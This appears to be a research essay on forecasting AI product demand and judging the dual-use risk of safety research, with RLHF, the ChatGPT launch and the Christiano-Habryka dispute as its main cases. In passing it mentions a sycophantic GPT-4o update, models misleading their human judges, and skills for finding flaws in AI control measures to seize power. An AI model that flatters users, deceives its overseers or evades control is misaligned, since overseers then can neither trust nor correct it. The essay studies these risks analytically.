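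This was a better private test than ChatGPT's, since Anthropic's engineers were the kind of people who would later pay for the product. But the public adopted Claude Code slowly after its release in February 2025, and use rose sharply only in May, when Anthropic released stronger models. A forecast based on the first few months of sales would have been too low. Cherny also misjudged how the product would spread. In Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November*, he explained that he had thought Anthropic should sell it to the managers of large companies, but individual programmers tried it at home and brought it to work. By early 2026, Claude Code accounted for 4 per cent of public code contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*.

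Of these cases, only Anthropic's growth in early 2026 has a forecast and an outcome in the same units. Amodei said that the company had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth in a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter (CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*). VentureBeat reported that this left the company short of computing power.

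The annual rate makes the error look larger than it was. Growth of 80-fold a year is about 3.0-fold a quarter ($80^{1/4}$), and the top of Anthropic's range, 10-fold a year, is about 1.8-fold a quarter ($10^{1/4}$). At the end of the quarter, the company was about 1.7 times as large as in its most optimistic plan, a miss of 0.23 orders of magnitude. If growth had continued at that rate for a year, the miss would have been 0.9 orders of magnitude, close to that of the highest bet on ChatGPT's first week.

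### Products that disappointed

In March 2023, OpenAI launched plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, such as the travel site Expedia. Developers built many of them, and some also wanted to use them through the API. But within a few months, Altman told developers that plugins, apart from the one for browsing the web, did not seem to have found a market (Readwise's *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*). OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations in March 2024 and shut the feature down in April.

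An OpenAI employee had predicted that most people would move to GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can make without writing code. OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024 and, in *Introducing the GPT Store*, promised a programme to pay builders in the United States according to how much people used their GPTs. GPTs did replace plugins, but Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, says that apps and connectors then replaced GPTs as the way to link ChatGPT to other services. GPTs are weaker evidence of an overestimate than plugins are, because they can still be useful for other things. OpenAI has not given up on the general idea, and in July 2026 it renamed its app directory the Plugin Directory.

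That same month, OpenAI combined ChatGPT with Codex, its coding agent, in one app, and users complained that it was too complicated. Brockman called the design temporary and said that the separate tab for work would disappear by the end of the year. But Codex went from 5 million to 10 million users in a few days, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI змінить ChatGPT після хвилі критики користувачів* (2026). Some of the new users may have tried it only because it had appeared in an app they already had.

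### How the cases compare

| Case | Direction expected | Direction observed | Error in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Slightly better liked | Better liked in the A/B test, then a backlash | Reaction much stronger than expected; no figure |
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, August 2025 | Welcome, apart from a few heavy users | Usage up, with a revolt by attached users | Too few objectors expected; no figure |
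| Fewer names in ChatGPT, 2026 | Better liked | Complaints from some users | Unknown |
| ChatGPT images, March 2025 | Up, as with DALL-E 3 | Up | Far too low; "orders of magnitude" according to OpenAI |
| Claude Code, 2025 | Up, through sales to large companies | Up, through individual programmers | Too low; no figure |
| Anthropic's growth, early 2026 | Up, at most tenfold a year | Up, at a rate of 80-fold a year | 0.23 orders of magnitude too low over the quarter |
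| ChatGPT and Codex combined, July 2026 | More Codex users | Twice as many, with complaints about the design | No forecast known |
| Plugins, 2023 | Up | Little use apart from browsing | Too high; no figure |
| GPT Store, 2024 | Up | GPTs replaced plugins, then lost ground to apps | Probably too high; no figure |

Companies were mostly right that new products and features would attract users, but wrong about how many. Predictions about changes to ChatGPT's personality are harder to judge, because usage could rise while some of the most committed users were angry, and whether the reaction was positive or negative depends on whose reaction is counted.

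The table can't show how often AI companies misjudge a launch, because journalists write about surprises and rarely about launches that go as planned. Choudhry mentioned dozens of launches in the months before images, some of them very large, and the table includes none of them. If images were the only surprise in 40 launches, OpenAI's record would be rather good.

The selection probably also favours underestimates, because chief executives readily post that a product is "more popular than we expected", while companies tend to drop their failures quietly. Altman's remark about plugins survives only in copies because, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI asked for the original article to be taken down. So the larger number of underestimates here is not good evidence that companies usually guess too low.

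The nine cases are also not independent. Seven come from OpenAI, and the company made GPT-5 less flattering partly because GPT-4o had been too flattering. But even a few hand-picked cases are enough to show that OpenAI's failure to foresee the reaction to ChatGPT was not a one-off. OpenAI was badly wrong about demand again in 2025, when it had more than two years of data and the most popular chatbot in the world.

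### Have live experiments helped?

A/B tests are good at predicting what they measure, which is usually how individual users react over a short period. The test of the flattering update correctly showed that people liked it, but it could not predict how they would react once they compared their experiences. Someone told that their business idea is brilliant may well be pleased until they see on social media that ChatGPT has been telling everybody the same thing.

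An A/B test, like the private test of ChatGPT, leaves out people who are not yet users, and much of the image generator's growth came from such people seeing its pictures elsewhere. Releasing the feature in one country first would have given a better forecast, although the result might have depended on whether the company chose India.

Experiments could have helped more with GPT-5. OpenAI had 700 million weekly users, so it could have taken GPT-4o away from one in a thousand of them, or 700,000 people, for a week and read their complaints. That would probably have revealed users' attachment to GPT-4o, if not its full extent.

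Rare harms need large samples, but ChatGPT has plenty of users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users. In a test on 10,000 people that is seven, and an update that raised the rate by half would bring the number to ten or eleven, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs roughly

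$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people. For a rise from 0.07 to 0.105 per cent, this gives about 112,000. Two groups of that size would have been less than 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025. Such a test would still miss harm that takes months to develop, and it would expose 112,000 people to an update that might be bad for them. It also works only if someone checks for the harm. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet begun to search conversations for signs of distress.

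## What does the case imply for judging dual-use risk in advance?

Someone could conclude from ChatGPT that nobody can judge dual-use research before the fact. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. OpenAI's staff knew more about ChatGPT than anyone else, and they still underestimated its popularity by a factor of ten or more.
2. Nobody can decide whether dual-use research is worth the risk without estimating the size of its side effects.
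3. People who judge such research will estimate its side effects no better than OpenAI's staff estimated the number of users.
4. So judgements about dual-use research are unreliable.

The staff did miss by that much, but people discuss the launch because it was a surprise, and one famous surprise can't show how often well-informed people are wrong. Even if such surprises are rare, one can account for most of the harm. Suppose that 40 research projects each seem likely to bring powerful AI forward by one day. If 39 of them do and the other brings it forward by 100 days, the forecasters were right about nearly every project, but the exception accounts for 72 per cent of the total acceleration.

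User numbers are also a poor measure of harm, as the much smaller change in OpenAI's valuation suggests. But Christiano and Habryka already knew how popular ChatGPT was when they argued about RLHF, and their estimates of its effect still differed by a factor of about ten. A pessimist about judging dual-use risk in advance could therefore cite that disagreement instead of user numbers.

The claim that a decision requires an estimate of size is the weakest part of the argument. A reviewer only has to know whether the acceleration exceeds what they would accept. The two men's disagreement therefore matters only to reviewers whose limit lies between a few days and about eight weeks. Someone who would accept three months for the sake of RLHF's benefits, for example, can go ahead on either estimate. A funder choosing between two equally promising projects only needs to know which has the larger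 side effects.

### How much time is in dispute

The table combines each man's estimate for the launch with two possible shares for RLHF, a half and a quarter. Habryka gave the figure of a half, but a quarter fits the evidence better if the alternative to RLHF was good supervised training. Christiano gave no percentage.

| RLHF's share of the effect | Launch saved 1 to 4 weeks (Christiano) | Launch saved 8 to 16 weeks (Habryka) |
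|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2 to 7 days | 2 to 4 weeks |
| A half | 4 days to 2 weeks | 4 to 8 weeks |

The whole range is about two days to eight weeks, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. Changing RLHF's share from a quarter to a half only doubles the result. Most of the range comes from disagreement about the launch, so even a perfect experiment on RLHF would leave most of the dispute unresolved.

Christiano's guess of a few days for his own work fits the lowest of these figures, though the two are not quite comparable. He thought safety-minded people had sped up AI mainly by helping to train large language models, especially GPT-3. They did that on purpose, so a review limited to the accidental side effects of safety research would have missed it.

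Christiano also gave a rough upper limit. He expected that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. Over the five and a half years or so between the first RLHF paper and ChatGPT, that would be less than three weeks for all safety research together. Habryka's figure for RLHF alone is higher. Someone objected that safety researchers have had more than their share of valuable ideas, and named Christiano's work on human feedback as a prime example. Christiano had already said that the facts of a particular case can override his rule.

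How much harm comes from speeding up AI development by a week depends on when the week is lost. Christiano thought a week's acceleration did not do major harm, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was going on in 2018. If RLHF shortened an early stage of AI development and left the later stages as long as before, safety researchers lost only a week of that early work. But some work takes a fixed amount of time however many people do it. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, an essay from 2026, gives the examples of campaigning for a pause in AI development, raising money for a new alignment technique and developing technology to verify how companies use their computers. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* cites alignment researcher Nate Soares's similar point that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up.

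### Can reviewers rank research instead?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure which kinds of safety research overlap with making AI more capable. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general abilities such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined these into one capabilities score per model, using the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the scores. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test, with every safety test scored so that higher meant safer.

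| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 89% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as judged by a model | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | People's votes between two models' replies | 62% |
| Calibration error | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts meant to get round its safeguards | −31% |
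| Sycophancy | Whether it avoids repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. By that standard, MT-Bench is hardly distinguishable from an ordinary test of ability. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they examined correlated closely with general capabilities, and that intuitive arguments were a poor guide to which ones did. For example, jailbreak tests and older tests with deliberately difficult text can both seem to measure how well a model resists an attack. But more capable models scored higher on some of the older tests and tended to score lower on jailbreak tests.

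This is useful for choosing tests but doesn't quite answer a reviewer's question. A high correlation shows that more capable models do better on a safety test, but not that research aimed at the test will make models more capable. The study also measured ability rather than commercial value, and InstructGPT was a commercial success even though RLHF made it slightly worse at some academic tests. A research project could therefore have no effect on the capabilities score and still bring a lot of money into AI. The study didn't cover interpretability, research into what goes on inside a model, because the field had no well-established tests.

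Later work has mostly compared areas of research by argument. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*) cited RLHF as a safety technique that also improves performance. They thought that a method for proving how much computing a company had used to train a model would probably not advance AI capabilities, and neither would shared safety procedures that only set down what everyone already knows. They considered shared research software riskier because people could use it for ordinary AI development, though they thought the extra effect might be minimal because so much of it already exists. These judgements rank the areas roughly but don't estimate the size of the effects.

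*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also identified safety advances that give a company little competitive edge, and compared them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Someone who wants to do safety research without speeding up AI could reasonably start with these. But they can't replace alignment research, since checking how much computing a company has used, for example, doesn't make its model behave well.

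The 2026 essay considers a harder case, in which some researchers want to make AI better at philosophy and other reasoning without clear right answers so that it can help with alignment. The essay argues that weakness in this kind of reasoning also limits AI's ability to do AI research, and compares such plans to RLHF. It also cites asking a model to "think step by step", which looked like a harmless trick for getting better answers and later led to reasoning models.

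Someone who replied to the essay at length agreed that such side effects exist but thought they were small, because AI companies are already trying so hard to automate AI research. This person was more concerned about skills that could help an AI seize power but that companies have no reason to train, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to control it. Few people are working on those skills, so even a small research project could make a large difference. If that is right, reviewers should worry most about dangerous abilities that few others are developing, and less about whether a project will improve an ordinary product.

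Leike had considered the same problem by March 2022. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* notes that his post proposing the use of AI to help with alignment research discussed the risk of speeding up AI development, but describes his answer as confusing.

### What did RLHF do for safety?

Christiano defended RLHF mainly by arguing that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until they have tried the simple solutions. Before 2017, people could say that human feedback would eventually fail, perhaps because an AI would learn to mislead its judges, but nobody had a working system in which to look for this. It was also hard to persuade other researchers that RLHF wouldn't solve some future problem when nobody had used it to solve a present one.

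He thought RLHF had practical uses too. Some more ambitious proposals need the same techniques, including *debate*, in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Building RLHF also gave researchers experience in turning ideas into working systems. It helped them rule out some unnecessary work as well, because a lot of earlier alignment research would have been needed only if learning from human judgements had required an impractical number of judgements.

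These benefits are plausible, but their value is hard to judge. Christiano was assessing his own research, and he conceded that much of the follow-up work had not worked well on GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. That error is as large as the worst among the typical guesses in OpenAI's Slack poll. The strongest argument he saw against his own impact was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on things that suited small models.

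The benefits of dual-use research can be as hard to forecast as the harm, and they may arrive late or be smaller than expected. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* covers both RLHF's effect on capabilities and the worry that reinforcement learning could make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow. Other critics said that RLHF would hide problems rather than solve them. Christiano replied that companies would otherwise have hidden the same problems with cruder methods, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model deceiving its overseers.

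He also thought that critics were wrong to judge research by its ratio of safety to capabilities. A project that achieves one unit of safety and no capabilities has an infinitely good ratio, but he would rather have one that achieves ten units of safety and one of capabilities. He preferred to score a project by

$$\text{value} = \text{safety progress} - X \times \text{acceleration}$$

where $X$ is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. The project with side effects is then worth $10 - X$ and the other is worth 1, so the project with side effects is better whenever $X$ is below 9. This seems right to me as a way of comparing projects that take the same effort, but it leaves a reviewer with three uncertain numbers to estimate.

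### Three ways of deciding

Suppose a reviewer in early 2022 had to decide whether safety researchers should work on RLHF, debate, interpretability or AI-written feedback, in which a model judges answers in place of contractors. The reviewer could object to any research that seems likely to improve products, or could judge research by how much it would speed up AI development, using either the best guess or the highest plausible estimate.

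The last two need numbers, and we can reuse the earlier formula for the launch. A technique that arrives $D$ weeks early and speeds up AI development by a fraction $g$ in the meantime saves about $D\,g/(1+g)$ weeks. The inputs below are invented, but someone could have defended them at the time.

| Research | Best guess of $D$ and $g$ | Acceleration | Upper range of $D$ and $g$ | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
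| RLHF | 26 weeks, 2% | 4 days | 52 weeks, 10% | 33 days |
| Debate | 104 weeks, 0.1% | Under 1 day | 104 weeks, 5% | 35 days |
| Interpretability | 104 weeks, 0.1% | Under 1 day | 104 weeks, 2% | 14 days |
| AI-written feedback | 26 weeks, 3% | 5 days | 52 weeks, 15% | 47 days |

Doubling the head start and multiplying the gain in pace by five turns roughly Christiano's estimate for RLHF into roughly Habryka's. Debate was much further from being useful than RLHF, but its upper range is about the same because companies would have taken longer to develop it themselves.

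A reviewer who objected to anything that improves products would have rejected RLHF, since OpenAI's customers were already choosing tuned models. The reviewer would also have rejected AI-written feedback, which promised the same benefits with fewer paid contractors, but would probably have allowed interpretability research. In a later discussion, one participant could not name a leading model that owed its accuracy to interpretability research, though another cited a new model design from December 2022 as a sign that this might change. It is unclear how the reviewer would have judged debate, because it would improve products only if it worked.

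This approach has the advantage that people need to foresee only the direction, which they could do. But it would have ruled out a lot of research. Christiano pointed out that unreliable systems and confident falsehoods are among the main obstacles to selling AI, so research on robustness and honesty improves products too. The approach would also have achieved little by 2022, because OpenAI already had a separate team putting RLHF into products, and that team would have been unlikely to stop just because the alignment researchers did.

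A reviewer who went by the best guess, with a limit of three weeks per project, would have approved all four projects. The researchers would have kept every benefit that Christiano claims, and if Habryka is right about RLHF, the loss was 4 to 8 weeks.

A reviewer's best guess, the median, is also lower than the mean. If the median for RLHF is 4 days, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 33, a lognormal distribution gives a mean of about 16 days. That is still within the three-week limit, but a reviewer with a ten-day limit would approve RLHF based on the median and reject it based on the mean, even though both come from the same forecast.

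With the same three-week limit, a reviewer who went by the upper range would have approved only interpretability and rejected both RLHF and debate. A reviewer who considers the largest plausible harm should also consider the largest plausible benefit, and researchers hoped debate would one day help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Rejecting debate because of a one-in-ten chance of losing five weeks makes little sense unless the reviewer also thinks it is unlikely to work.

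Upper ranges are also easy to inflate. One participant who wanted safety researchers to avoid general capabilities work still warned against excessive caution, because even discussing AI risk publicly draws attention to AI and might bring in investment. But researchers have an obvious reason to choose a low figure for their own projects. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* observes that such reasoning is fuzzy enough to support any conclusion, so people tend to conclude that their own work does more good than harm.

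For most projects, the average seems the best basis for a decision, with the upper range as a reason to look for precautions. A reviewer worried about 33 days of acceleration from RLHF could still approve the research and ask for a say in how the company releases the results.

### Should anyone keep AI less useful on purpose?

Christiano had a more general objection to holding back research because it improves products. He compared doing so to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. This might make sense for someone who only wants lower taxes, but it is a bad way to reduce the harm that taxes do. Similarly, keeping AI bad at following instructions might slow investment, but people would have to put up with worse AI in the meantime. He also thought it unrealistic to hope that nobody would think of RLHF and that companies would therefore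 never use it.

The case for caution is that a product's failures can keep it off the market. *When is AI safety research harmful?* gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, which no company could sell at a profit. Research that prevents the killings makes the robot worth selling. That is plainly good if the robot is then safe, but dangerous if the research removes only the failures that customers notice and leaves a rarer, much worse one. The danger is greater if most of the damage would fall on people other than the company and its customers.

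The tax analogy works as an argument against deliberately keeping AI bad, but it works less well against a safety researcher who decides to work on something else. Nobody has a duty to improve OpenAI's chatbot, and leaving that work to the company isn't sabotage. But Christiano would presumably reply that a field which avoids every problem of practical interest will learn very little about how AI systems go wrong.

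### What could have changed the outcome?

OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in early 2022, and no race followed. Google's "code red" came after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that anyone could try. A precaution would therefore have made the most difference if it had affected that release.

*Recording forecasts with ranges* would have been the easiest measure. OpenAI could have asked each employee for a number of users that they thought ChatGPT had only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, instead of a single best guess. If several had written down a million, the people assessing the risk would have had a reason to consider what a million users would mean. The record could also be used today to check whether the staff were overconfident or just unlucky. But with only a better forecast, OpenAI would probably have bought more servers and launched anyway.

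Forecasters from outside the team would have had less reason to favour the project and might have known about XiaoIce's hundreds of millions of users, but they would have known less about the model. Christiano complained that people in the safety community who worry about side effects often don't know the relevant facts and overestimate how much their own community matters. A sensible compromise would be for the team to supply the facts and for outsiders to write down their estimates before seeing anyone else's. One respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that research on predicting new AI capabilities could itself help people develop them, which might offset the benefits for safety.

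A staged release could have changed what happened. OpenAI had servers for about 100,000 users, so it could have admitted that many and then paused to decide what to do. In the earlier example of a chatbot that starts with 1,000 users and doubles twice a day, the total passes 100,000 after a little over three days. OpenAI would have learnt within a week that its guesses were far too low, while most of the public still had no access.

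But a pause helps only if the company has agreed in advance what would make it stop. High demand is normally a reason to expand, and OpenAI responded to it by finding more computers. Screenshots from the first 100,000 users might also have alarmed Google even if OpenAI had let no one else in. And if Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have alerted everyone anyway, even a fully successful pause would have delayed the rush by at most about 15 weeks.

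OpenAI could have kept the benefits of RLHF without releasing a free chatbot if it had made separate decisions about research, publication and launch. People often treat these as one decision. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, published two weeks after the launch, Buck (2022) tried to distinguish the different things people might mean when they argue about RLHF.

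Anthropic had already shown that a company could make these decisions separately. In April 2022 it published its methods for training a chatbot with RLHF but kept the chatbot private, even though, according to Christiano, it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. He thought this was a reasonable model to follow, and that critics should object to companies generating hype for their own benefit rather than to safety research that improves products.

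The estimates all support him on this point. Abandoning RLHF would have avoided perhaps a quarter or a half of the acceleration caused by the launch, but would have lost all of RLHF's safety benefits. Holding back ChatGPT until GPT-4 was ready would have avoided most of the acceleration, but would have deprived OpenAI of some user feedback. By Christiano's figures, the delay would have avoided up to four weeks of acceleration, and by Habryka's, up to the full 15 weeks between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

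Dual-use risk is hard to judge in advance because researchers seldom control the launch. Christiano left OpenAI almost two years before ChatGPT came out, and even the board learnt about the launch from social media. A researcher starting a project has to consider what the company will do with the results in five years, when someone else may be in charge.

Researchers probably have the most influence before they begin, when the company still needs them. They could ask it to agree to a review before any large public release and to let someone outside the product team delay the release. For the research itself, the 2026 essay similarly suggests that critics try to find flaws in a dual-use project, in public where possible, and that the researchers write down beforehand how they will handle a dangerous result. A written policy would at least make it harder for a team to find something valuable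 and then decide it had never been dangerous.
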